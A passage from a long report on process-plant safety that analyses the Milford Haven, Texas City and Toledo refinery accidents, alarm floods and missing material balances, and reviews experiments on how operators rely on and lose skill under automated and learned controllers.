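The operators had good reason to trust the display. A control system often shows the valve opening it has commanded, and that number stays the same if the valve sticks. They also had many other possible explanations for the column's abnormal behavior, because the storm had upset everything around it.

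The operators could have caught the error by checking the next column, where liquid would have been arriving if the valve had been open. The control system made that check awkward because it showed the unit in detailed pieces with no overview. It did not calculate the material balance (how much material enters a piece of equipment compared with how much leaves), and the operators did not know how to calculate it themselves.

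Alarms took up time the two operators might have used to work out what was wrong. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, they received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If an operator needed five seconds to read and acknowledge each alarm, all 275 would have taken 23 minutes, more than the roughly 21 minutes the two had between them, even without acting on any of the alarms.

HSE also found that the company had maintained its equipment and instruments poorly, had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and had tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down. The attempt to keep running is easier to understand given that each symptom looked like a problem the operators could fix, and nothing on their screens connected the symptoms to one closed valve.

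HSE recommended that computerised control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of the material balance, and that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can deal with. The industry responded to the advice on alarms in 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published Publication 191, a guide to alarm system design that refineries still use. The control room at Texas City was still not following the advice on overviews and balances in 2005, eleven years after the Milford Haven accident.

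### Texas City, 2005: a reading that fell as the tower filled

The tower at Texas City was a 170-foot (52 m) distillation column that separated raffinate, a petrol-like mixture, into a light and a heavy part. Feed entered near the middle, and the heavy part left through a valve at the bottom. BP restarted the tower on the night of 22 March 2005, after a month of maintenance. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs what happened next from the control system's records and 370 interviews.

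The tower's only working level gauge covered a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet. An alarm sounded when the gauge read 72%, and a separate switch should have sounded a second alarm at about 78%. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. as the night shift filled the tower. The second never sounded, and the shift kept filling until the gauge read 99%. That reading implied a level of about 9 feet, but the actual level was 13.3 feet, above the gauge's range. The night shift then stopped the startup and left the day shift a one-line note in the logbook.

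At 9:51 a.m. the day shift's board operator, who ran the unit from the central control room, began feeding the tower again. The written procedure required him to put the bottom valve in automatic, with a setpoint of 50%. He closed it instead, because he believed he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage. The person who gave the instruction thought he had been talking about the light raffinate. Liquid kept flowing into the tower for the next three hours while almost none left.

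| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The reading fell as the level rose because the gauge measured how strongly the liquid lifted a cylinder hanging in it. Once the liquid covered the cylinder completely, the lift depended only on the liquid's density. At 9:55 operators had lit the furnace that heats the tower, and as the raffinate warmed, it became less dense and lifted the cylinder less. A fall in the reading from 97% to 78% takes a drop in density of about 20%, roughly what happens to a petrol-like liquid between room temperature and 150°C.

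### Why the operator believed the gauge

The board operator had seen the level drop during earlier startups as the tower heated up, so he expected a slow fall from 97%. He could not recall a startup at a level as low as 50%. Operators there kept the level high because an empty tower would cut the flow through the furnace and could damage the furnace. The board operator thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the gauge's range, which it did all morning.

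Other signs were consistent with the gauge. The second high-level alarm was silent, which he took as confirmation that the level had dropped. A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day of heavy raffinate leaving the tower, when little or none was. Operators could not read the level through the sight glass, a window on the side of the tower, because it had been dirty for years.

The gauge showed the level at 97%, so an alarm set at 78% should have been sounding. Its silence meant that either the alarm had failed or the gauge was wrong. The operator could not have worked this out because nobody on the crew knew the alarm's set point, which wasn't in the procedure, the control data or the training materials. The alarm at 72% stayed on from 3:09 a.m. until the explosion, more than ten hours later, and an alarm that is always on during a startup gives operators no new information.

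At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower jumped because the rising liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew attributed this to overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups, and vented some gas. The operator had begun to worry that no heavy raffinate was leaving, and at 12:42 he started opening the bottom valve. Liquid began to flow out at 12:59.

By then, opening the valve made the overflow come sooner. The hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the upper part of the tower heated up quickly and its contents expanded. By 1:04 more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it, but the level still rose. At 1:14 the liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down to the relief valves. The valves opened for six minutes and released about 51,900 gallons into a drum with an open stack.

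Because the drum's high-level alarm hadn't sounded, the operator concluded that leftover gas was causing the pressure. Investigators later found corrosion and a hole in the alarm's float. Liquid shot out of the stack, and nobody had stopped the feed when the vapour exploded at 1:20 p.m. Fifteen contractors died in and around trailers near the unit, and 180 people were hurt.

### The sum that nobody could see

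Comparing the flow into the unit with the flow out of it would have revealed the overfilling hours earlier. The two flows appeared on separate screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference.

The tower held 154,800 gallons when full, or about 910 gallons per foot of height. The feed was 20,000 barrels a day. At 42 gallons a barrel, that is 35,000 gallons an hour, enough to raise the level 38 feet an hour with the outlet shut. Between 9:51 and 11:16 the level should have risen about 54 feet. Added to the 13.3 feet left by the night shift, that makes about 68 feet, close to the 67 feet in CSB's reconstruction.

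Even with the false flow meter, the operator could have calculated that the level was rising. Subtracting the 4,100 barrels a day that appeared to be leaving still leaves a surplus of 15,900, enough to raise the level about 30 feet an hour. An operator who started from the gauge's reading of 8.85 feet and believed both flow readings would have calculated a level of about 52 feet at 11:16, when the gauge showed less than 9. A slightly inaccurate meter can't explain a mismatch that large. The calculation takes two minutes, but the procedure didn't mention it, and the operator was running three units.

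Repairing the gauge would not have shown operators how full the tower was. A correctly calibrated gauge with a 5-foot span would have read 100% all morning, whether the tower held 10 feet or 150. Operators had seen this before, because the level had gone above the gauge's range in 15 of the last 19 startups, including this one, and had stayed there for more than an hour in eight of them. An accurate gauge would have removed the falsely reassuring drop in the reading, but only the balance of flow in and out, or a second gauge higher up, could have shown the actual level.

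### Staffing, training and the records of 19 startups

BP had estimated that one board operator needed about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift to run the three units in steady operation, and a startup adds much more work. A 2001 review had called for two board operators during planned startups, but BP did not provide a second one for this section of the unit. The experienced supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and the remaining supervisor knew little about the unit. The board operator was working his 29th 12-hour day in a row. CSB estimates that he had slept about 1.5 hours less than usual each night, a total of 43.5 hours, and considers fatigue a likely contributor. BP had also cut its central training staff from 28 to eight, and operators had no simulator on which to practise startups and upsets.

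After the accident, BP emphasised that following the procedure would have prevented it, which is probably correct. With the valve in automatic and the setpoint at 50%, a reading of 97% would have made the loop open the valve, and even the false 78% would have kept it open. So an ordinary PID loop using the same faulty gauge would probably have drained the tower, though partly by luck, because the false reading happened to stay above the setpoint. If the liquid's density had fallen far enough to bring the reading below 50%, the loop would have closed the valve while the tower was full.

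CSB replied that the operators were doing what everyone did. Its investigators checked the control system's records of 19 startups over five years, including the last one. In 18 of them, the level had swung widely, and operators often ran the valve by hand to control the swings. Only one startup had kept both level and pressure within their limits. The high-level alarm had gone off 65 times and had been on for more than 50 hours in total. In two startups since the beginning of 2003, the pressure had been high enough that the relief valves had probably opened. Managers had access to all these records, but engineers and supervisors told the investigators that they hadn't known about these problems. The startup procedure was out of date, but BP's managers still certified it every year.

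BP emphasized procedure, while the CSB focused on management. Both explanations of the cause can be true, but they lead to different fixes. Telling the next operator to follow the procedure does not change the swings in level, the risk to the furnace, or the reasons operators ignored the procedure.

CSB's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* recommends that BP equip its distillation towers to prevent overfilling, for example with several level indicators and automatic controls, and set up its control displays to show the material balance clearly. CSB also asked BP to appoint a board member with expertise in process safety and to improve its incident reporting. BP accepted an urgent recommendation to commission an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker. In January 2007 the panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries,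 one of which was in Ohio.

### Toledo, 2022: twelve hours of alarms

The Ohio refinery, near Toledo, had a day-long emergency on 20 September 2022 that started in the naphtha hydrotreater, a unit that uses hydrogen to remove sulphur from naphtha. Reuters (2023) reports that a relief valve on the unit's feed opened at 3:20 a.m. and again at 8 a.m. Another valve upstream opened at about the same time and began to vibrate. The vibration made the piping leak 63,625 pounds of naphtha, and the refinery's emergency team isolated the leak.

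The disturbance then spread through connected units. According to CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a bypass of the coker gas plant, which processes gas from another part of the refinery, was followed by instability in the main crude oil tower. The level rose too high in the drum that collects liquid from the top of that tower, and then a second tower, the absorber stripper, overflowed. Liquid naphtha eventually reached the fuel gas mix drum, which normally contains only vapour and supplies gas to the refinery's boilers and furnaces. It began to fill the drum at about 6:09 p.m., according to CSB's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023), and flowed on through the vapour pipes to the burners, several of which began to give off thick smoke.

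Employees drained liquid naphtha from the drum. It formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire and killed two of the employees, who were brothers. Insurance Journal (2024) puts the release at over 23,000 pounds, little more than a third of the morning's leak. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024) estimates property damage at about $597 million, including the loss of use of the refinery.

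In the 12 hours before the Toledo fire, the operators received more than 3,700 alarms, according to Chemistry World's report on the CSB's findings. That is an average of about 51 every ten minutes. Alarm specialists usually define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. At the average rate, five operators sharing the alarms equally would each have been at about that threshold for the whole 12 hours. The peak rates must have been much higher.

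A flood delays the response to important alarms because alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. If an operator needs a minute to find the right screen, decide what is wrong and act, and an alarm arrives every 12 seconds, the backlog grows by four alarms a minute. After an hour, 240 are waiting, and an operator who took them in order would reach the next new alarm four hours late. In practice, operators silence alarms in batches and look for the ones that matter, so their response depends on how well they know the plant and how much attention they have left. CSB found that the flood overwhelmed and distracted the operators and delayed their response to critical alarms.

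### The decisions at Toledo

The misreading at Toledo differed in kind from the other two. The operators had much of the information they needed, but it was scattered among thousands of signals about several units. CSB names preventing liquid overflow, managing abnormal situations, the alarm flood, and learning from earlier incidents as the four safety issues, and does not include false instrument readings among them.

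Staff had to think clearly through a series of decisions. They had to judge whether to keep an unstable crude tower running and where to send its naphtha. A high level in the tower's overhead drum was a warning that liquid might flow into equipment meant for gas. Once liquid was in the mix drum, they had to choose between draining it at once and first finding a safe place to drain it. AIHA's *CSB* (2024), a summary by an American occupational hygiene association, says that decisions by board operators responding to the hydrotreater upset led to the overfilled drum.

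The Toledo operators' beliefs at each step are harder to establish than those at Texas City. Probably few of them expected liquid in the fuel gas system, which normally handles only gas. Smoke was pouring from the boilers, so they had to deal with the drum urgently, and draining is the obvious way to remove liquid from a vessel. CSB also examined stop work authority, the right of any worker to halt a job that looks unsafe. That right is hard to use 12 hours into an emergency, when the job that looks unsafe is also supposed to end it.

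The Toledo refinery relied on people to prevent an overflow, and CSB discusses this reliance separately from the safeguards it calls ineffective. An interlock that shut off the flow at a high level would have acted whether or not anyone had noticed the alarm. The alarm flood mattered so much because the refinery instead depended on an operator noticing the alarm and responding to it.

Chemistry World reports that BP investigated a related incident in the same area of the refinery in 2019 but did not develop new safety measures to prevent another. CSB's timeline for the mix drum begins in 2007, 15 years before the fire, and the report also discusses the findings from Texas City.

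CSB addressed four recommendations to the Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the refinery, two to the American Petroleum Institute and one to the International Society of Automation, which writes standards for alarm systems. The company has acted on the recommendation about alarm floods, and CSB has closed it. The company rewrote its alarm policy to include the relevant guidance from EEMUA's Publication 191, first published five years after the Milford Haven accident. It now measures alarm floods daily and monthly, and must find a remedy each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. This is a sensible response, though the company is counting floods after they happen.

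### Separating the causes

The investigators' findings fit under a few headings, and the accidents differ in which ones carry the weight.

| Cause | Milford Haven | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instrument or display | Shut valve shown as open | False level and outflow readings; two silent alarms | Not among CSB's four issues |
| Missing overview | Unit shown in pieces; no material balance | Flow in and flow out on separate screens; no balance | Trouble spread across several units |
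| Too many alarms | 275 in 10.7 minutes | Few, but one stayed on for ten hours | More than 3,700 in 12 hours |
| Staffing and training | Operators could not calculate a balance | One tired operator for three units; no simulator | Weak handling of abnormal situations |

The table leaves out trust in the display because it is hard to count as a fault. Operators have to believe most readings, and nearly all of them are right. At Milford Haven and Texas City, operators had no easy way to check a reading they had begun to doubt. A wrong instrument led to an accident only where the overview was missing as well. If the display had shown flow in and flow out side by side, the Texas City operator could have caught the broken gauge, alarm and flow meter by subtracting one flow from the other.

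Staffing matters because it affects whether operators catch the other problems. A second board operator at Texas City would have looked at the same screens and might have been misled too. But somebody with time to spare could have asked why three hours of feed had not raised the level, or sent a colleague to check the flow out of the unit. Fatigue also makes people slower to drop an explanation that no longer fits, and the crew kept returning to trapped gas and overheating as explanations until the last minutes.

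Fewer alarms would have helped at Toledo and Milford Haven, but not at Texas City, where the alarms that should have sounded were broken and the one that worked had been on since the night shift.

### The search for an accident with a learned controller

These accidents show how operators come to misread a plant. None of the plants was run by a learned controller, so the accidents can't show whether learned control makes this happen more or less often.

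There appears to be no public report of an industrial accident or near miss in which a learned controller was a cause. The closest events on record are much milder. BCOOLER returned control of its chiller plants to the old rules when limits conflicted or when it exceeded a limit by too much, and operators at Yokkaichi telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. Nobody reported harm in either case.

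The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because there has been little operation to observe. The Yokkaichi column and the two Kawasaki units, where a mistake could start a fire, have run under direct control for a combined total of about 11 years. If learned control caused one serious accident every ten years on a unit like these, a rate no refinery would tolerate, the chance of seeing none so far would still be about one in three (e^(−1.1) = 0.33). Google's data centers add many more hours, but a cooling fault there is more of a danger to computers than to people.

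Near misses would be even harder to find. The CSB investigates only releases in the United States that cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. When a controller makes an odd move and an operator corrects it, the event is recorded only in the company's log. At Texas City, even the operator's supervisors had not looked at the log, which showed that 17 earlier startups had gone outside their limits.

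A network trained on those 17 startups to copy the Texas City operators would have learned to fill the tower past the top of the gauge and run the bottom valve by hand, since that is what they usually did. This would have looked like good practice in the records, because none of the 17 had ended in an explosion. The log would also have contained the gauge's readings, not the true levels, so a model fitted to it could not have learned how high the liquid was above 9 feet. A program could have calculated a material balance from the two flow readings, but only if somebody had thought to include that calculation.

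A learned controller that runs a column steadily may well avoid some of these problems. It doesn't get tired after 29 shifts, and it can compare flow in with flow out every few seconds. But it can also compensate for a failing instrument so smoothly that nobody notices the fault, and if it hands over during an upset, the operator has to take control just as the alarms go off.

The old accidents are relevant because of when they happened. Texas City happened during a startup, and Milford Haven and Toledo each happened during an upset that had already lasted for hours. Amoco, which owned Texas City before BP, analysed 15 years of its own operations in 1996 and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal running. ENEOS and Yokogawa report their controllers' successes mainly from normal running, with disturbances such as rain or a change of crude. If software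 controls the plant in normal running and operators take over for startups and failures, they will have less practice for the conditions in which all three accidents developed.

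## Experiments: what operators know about a process that automation runs

The operators at Texas City and Milford Haven had to work out what was happening inside a vessel when some of their instruments gave wrong readings. Since before learned controllers existed, psychologists have asked whether people get worse at this when automation does the everyday work.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. In a process plant, that mostly means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge expected people to do this badly, for four reasons:

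- Manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use, and people build up that knowledge only through practice and feedback.
- A person who is controlling a process has an up-to-date picture of it in mind, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the plant.
- Nobody can keep watching closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
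- Automation tends to hand over when something is wrong, so the person taking over needs more skill than usual.

If all four are true, automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over when it fails. The better the automation works, the less practice they get, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She also expected the effect to be delayed, because the first people to monitor an automated plant have usually run it by hand and still have skills that their successors won't.

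Researchers can test the second and third premises in a laboratory within hours. Fading skill is harder to test because skills may take years to fade. The fourth premise is about plants, and the refinery accidents are consistent with it.

She also argues, partly from logic, that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, operators can't check those decisions one by one and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The Yokkaichi staff, who say their controller makes moves no person would think of, are in this position.

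### Controlling a system and watching it

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether people understand a system better when they control it. Eighteen people either steered a system that followed a moving target on a screen or watched it run. From time to time the system began to respond differently, and they had to detect the change. Those who steered detected the changes sooner and more accurately.

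Practice at controlling the system also made people better at monitoring it later, but practice at monitoring did not help them control it. Kessel and Wickens concluded that people who had controlled the system by hand relied on different cues when they monitored it.

Some of the advantage of being in control may come from the feel of the stick, which Kessel and Wickens tried to separate from sight in an earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*. A plant operator who types a valve opening into a DCS gets no such feel. However, the benefit that carried over to monitoring can't depend on feel at that moment, because a person who is only watching isn't holding a stick. If the result applies to plants, the operators who ran the Yokkaichi column by hand before 2022 should monitor the AI better than colleagues who joined later. But the experiment was small, and it used a task in which things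 change within seconds, whereas a column takes minutes or hours.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then failed. Afterwards, participants took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was going on). Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working out answers to passively receiving them.

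The loss depended on how much the expert system did. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the group that lost most had a system that made the decision and carried it out once the person agreed. They add that *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people had trouble returning to manual control mainly after using aids that carried out the actions.

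### When the aid is wrong

Manzey and colleagues ran experiments closer to plant work. They gave 56 engineering students a simulated space capsule in which a life-support system normally kept the oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits by itself. The simulation was revised from one that Hockey, Wastell and Sauer used in 1998 to study sleep loss. Nine faults could occur, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair.

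After a training session, 14 students worked without help throughout. The other three groups of 14 started without help, then spent three 40-minute blocks with an aid that diagnosed each fault. One group's aid also listed what to do, and another's carried out the whole plan once the student approved it. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the third block.

| What the aid did | Time to diagnose a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
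|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, then all actions after approval | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

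The aids were very useful the rest of the time. Students who had one diagnosed almost every fault correctly, against 91% for the group without. These figures give a rough idea of how reliable an aid has to be before it does more good than harm. If it is right with probability p, and 57% of people catch its mistakes, the share of correct diagnoses is

p + 0.57 × (1 − p)

This equals 91% when p is about 0.79. In the experiment, the aid was right about 18 of 19 faults, so students with an aid did much better on average. But the average counts every fault equally. A learned aid is most likely to be wrong about faults that were rare or missing in its training data, and some of those may be the most dangerous.

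Eleven of the 18 students who made the mistake had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that operators who fill in logs can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company that counts how often operators open the relevant screens could therefore conclude that they are checking the software when they are not taking in what the screens show.

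In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation right after a wrong diagnosis to ask what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything, four had looked at all the readings but could not recall them correctly, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

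Half of the 88 students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking carefully even after that. Operators whose software has run for years without a visible mistake are more like the students who had never seen a failure. The results suggest that letting operators see the controller or its adviser fail on a simulator before they rely on it could be an inexpensive precaution.

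Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a review that pools many experiments, attribute over-reliance to long periods in which the automation works properly. The results from the 88 students don't show this effect. Among those who had not seen a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. But the twenty correct diagnoses took only two hours, so the experiment is a weak test of how years of reliable automation would affect plant operators.

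All of these aids left the final decision to a person, as advisory mode does, and the students still accepted bad advice. How the aids divided the work mattered more once they were removed. In the last block of the first experiment, the 42 students who had used an aid worked without one again, and they diagnosed faults at least as well as they had at the start. Students who had been stabilising the system by hand had improved with practice, but those whose aid had done this for them were slightly worse at it than at the start. The effect was weak, and it is better evidence of missed practice than of lost skill.

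### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues tested AI advice in a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They compared people who had on-screen procedures with people who had the same procedures and AI advice. They report 47 participants, although their group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

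Each person dealt with three faults lasting 15 to 18 minutes each. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand to stop air from getting in and forming a flammable mixture. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The hardest began with a cooling fault that the operator could not repair from the control room. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms while a colleague outside dealt with the cause.

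The AI had two parts. A model that engineers had built from expert knowledge and physical equations identified the fault, sometimes before the alarm, and showed the relevant steps of the procedure. A reinforcement learning program then worked out the exact value to enter, such as a cooling water flow rate. The first part also gave a range for that value, and if the program's value fell outside it, the screen showed only the range.

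People with the AI reacted faster, brought the plant back sooner, set off fewer alarms and reported a lower workload than people without it. Speed matters in a real plant, but in these scenarios the outcomes, such as whether the plant shut down or overheated, were nearly the same in both groups. During the alarm flood, participants found it hard to recover the plant and follow the AI's values precisely.

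Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness rose with the AI, but in their results and discussion that it fell. The results section is more reliable because it describes the comparison itself. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the same trade-off, with better performance and less workload but awareness that may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance. Both papers come from the same project, so neither independently confirms the other.

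The experiment also didn't test what happens when the advice is wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated the learned program's values as the best possible and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. People who followed the values closely did better, but this may be because the advice helped or because capable people were better at following it. The range check protects operators against an out-of-range number from the learned part, but not against the expert-built model picking the wrong fault, which is the kind of mistake that misled 18 of Manzey's students.

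A larger study with the same simulator separates the AI's effect from those of better alarms and screens, which a plant would often get along with an AI adviser. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 people into four groups of 23. The first had the basic control room, the second also had fewer unimportant alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI. The last two groups had the same tools as the two groups that Abbas and colleagues compared, and may include the same people.

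### Where automation helps operators

A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes studies from the 1970s in which people seemed to detect failures better under automatic control than under manual control. Later experiments by Kessel and Wickens consistently found the opposite. Workload may explain part of the disagreement. Bainbridge cites a study in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. She also cites pilots who reported planning in more depth under autopilot during an aircraft emergency, presumably because they did not have to fly the aircraft at the same time. In abnormal weather, though, they reported planning less.

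An operator running three units, as at Texas City, is more like the pilot in an emergency than the person with one loop. If a learned controller took over two of the units during a startup, the operator could think harder about the third, provided that the controller could handle the startup and the operator used the free time to think about the process.

Operators can also learn a process with the help of automation. *Shadow operator* (2023) compared two novices learning to change the output of an air separation plant, which splits air into oxygen, nitrogen and other gases. One trained while a predictive controller worked on the same task, and the other trained without it. The first reached a higher and steadier level of skill more quickly, though with only two operators the difference could be one of talent. Both were then slow to take back control when the controller made wrong decisions.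 The shortest delay was 114 seconds, partly because a bad move in such a plant takes a while to show. Still, the novice who trained with the controller kept working on the process, which an operator does not do when the controller runs the plant directly.

How an aid affects the way people spend their time can also matter. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, the most automated aid announced its plan and carried it out unless the person vetoed it. People with this aid did better when they returned to manual control than people who had to carry out the advice themselves, apparently because they spent more of their time checking the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret. It still fits the idea that activity is what counts, since people with the most automated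 aid did less by hand but had more to think about. Mancuso (2025) and co-authors report that less automation supports awareness but makes the work more demanding.

### Students for hours, operators for years

The students in these experiments differ from plant operators in ways that bias the results in opposite directions. In Manzey's simulation a fault occurred about every seven minutes, so the students had no time to get bored, whereas at Yokkaichi the AI ran for 35 days without anyone taking over. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention, and they probably make people look more alert than operators on a quiet night shift would be.

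Experienced operators also know far more than a student with one day of training, and may recognise a wrong diagnosis that the student would accept. But experience does not fully protect them. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots who had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The pilots made more correct decisions with correct advice than without the aid, but they did worse with wrong advice, even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

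Laboratory experiments are weakest at studying skill loss. A student who learned a system yesterday has no long-standing skill to lose, and two hours with an aid can't reproduce the effects of four years of using one. Manzey and colleagues say that their weak results on returning to manual control may underestimate the real effect. The results could also overestimate it, because skills practised for 20 years may fade more slowly than skills learned in a single training session.

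The experiments give good reason to expect that some operators will accept wrong advice from a reliable system, and that fewer will if they have seen it fail beforehand. The share in a plant could be much higher or lower than the 43% in the first experiment. The experiments give little idea of how much an operator forgets in four years.

### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a study that measured the same operators' fault diagnosis before a learned controller took direct control and again some years later. Such a study would test Bainbridge's claim about fading skill in plants run by learned controllers.

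A simple experiment could test how well operators can still diagnose faults after a learned controller takes over. Before the controller takes direct control, each operator would diagnose ten faults, such as a drifting level gauge, a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, on the plant's training simulator with the controller turned off. After one year and again after three, the same operators would diagnose ten different faults of equal difficulty. Operators of a similar unit without a learned controller would take the same tests for comparison, because getting older, taking courses and getting used to simulator tests could also change the scores.

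One large site could supply enough operators for the study. If the average score fell from 85% to 70%, the uncertainty in that fall would be about 4 percentage points with 20 operators and ten faults each, or about 5 after allowing for a comparison crew of the same size. That is precise enough to detect a 15-point drop clearly, but not a 5-point one. These figures assume that all operators are about equally good and that their scores fall by about the same amount. If they differ widely, the study needs more operators.

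The testers should measure the change only among people who took both tests, because if the best diagnosticians retire, the crew's average falls even when nobody has forgotten anything. Recruits who have never run the unit by hand should be tested separately, because they are the later generation Bainbridge worried about. The testers should also include some faults that the controller would have hidden by compensating for them. Diagnosing faults would test knowledge of the plant, so the testers should also ask each operator to predict the controller's next move in an ordinary situation, which would test knowledge of the controller.

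Between simulator tests, DCS logs could provide some evidence without disturbing operators. Amazu and colleagues look for signs of trouble in measurements that a control system can log, such as the time to an operator's first action, the alarms acknowledged and the number of displays opened. These are easier to collect in daily work than data from eye trackers and other wearable sensors. Under direct control, however, operators take few manual actions, so the logs could supplement the simulator tests but not replace them.

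A before-and-after study at Yokkaichi or on the two Kawasaki units is possible only if the companies kept simulator scores from before the change. They could still compare operators who once ran the units by hand with colleagues who never did, although the first group would also be older and more experienced. Evonik's software is still in advisory mode, so the company could run the first round of tests before it moves to direct control.

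## Finding the fault: site engineers, vendors and remote centers

Faults in an automated plant can be hard to find because the controller corrects for their effects. Ordinary PID loops also hide faults, such as small leaks, in this way.

### A leak that the level display doesn't show

A vessel receives 100 tonnes of liquid an hour. A PID loop holds the level at 50% by moving the outlet valve, which normally stands at 60%. Then a pipe at the bottom of the vessel starts leaking 5 tonnes an hour. The level begins to fall, the loop closes the valve a little, and the level recovers. The valve now has to pass only 95 tonnes an hour, so if the flow is proportional to the opening, it settles at 60% × 0.95 = 57%.

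The level display is back at 50%, and it barely moved from there. With the error back at zero, the lasting 3-point change in the valve must come from the loop's integral term, (K/Ti) × ∫ e dt. If K is 1 and Ti is 10 minutes, the integral must reach 30 point-minutes, which it does if the level stays 1 point too low for half an hour. Hardly anyone would see that on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

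An operator who set the valve by hand would have a better chance of noticing the change, because the right setting for a feed of 100 tonnes an hour would now be 57% instead of the 60% that had been right for months. The operator might still miss it. If the feed usually varies between 95 and 105 tonnes an hour, the valve usually varies between 57% and 63%, so the operator has to notice that it is at 57% while the feed is at 100.

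Suppose the vessel has three outlets and a learned policy divides the flow among them, depending on the supply of waste heat and what each downstream unit can take. At noon yesterday the valves were 20, 25 and 15% open, and at noon today they are 30, 10 and 17% open. None of the valves has a usual position to compare these readings with. If the valves are the same size, the total opening has fallen from 60 to 57, but someone would have to know that the total matters and add it up. If the sizes or pressures differ, the total means little.

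Accurate flow meters would settle the question. If the inlet and outlet meters are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty in the difference is about 1.4 tonnes an hour, so a gap of 5 stands out. At 3%, the uncertainty is about 4 tonnes an hour, and a single reading proves little. Many vessels lack a meter on at least one outlet, which leaves the valve positions as the only evidence in the control room. Learned controllers hide drifting sensors in a similar way, as BCOOLER did at the chiller plants.

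A crude learned controller without an integral term, like the one Takami and colleagues trained on their water tanks, might reveal the leak sooner than a PID loop, because it would probably let the level settle a little lower. But an operator used to seeing the level a point or so off target would have little reason to investigate.

### Six checks, from the gauge up to the model

When a controller behaves oddly, it makes sense to check the instruments first and the model last, because each layer depends on the ones below it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, which probably dates from the 2000s, says engineers usually draw the control system as a pyramid, but it can be as fragile as a house of cards. A faulty thermometer makes a good model look bad, while the thermometer's accuracy doesn't depend on the model. The lower checks also cost less. The table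 applies these checks to the leak.

| Check | Question | In the leak example | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Is the reading right? | Compare the level gauge with a second gauge or a sight glass | Site staff |
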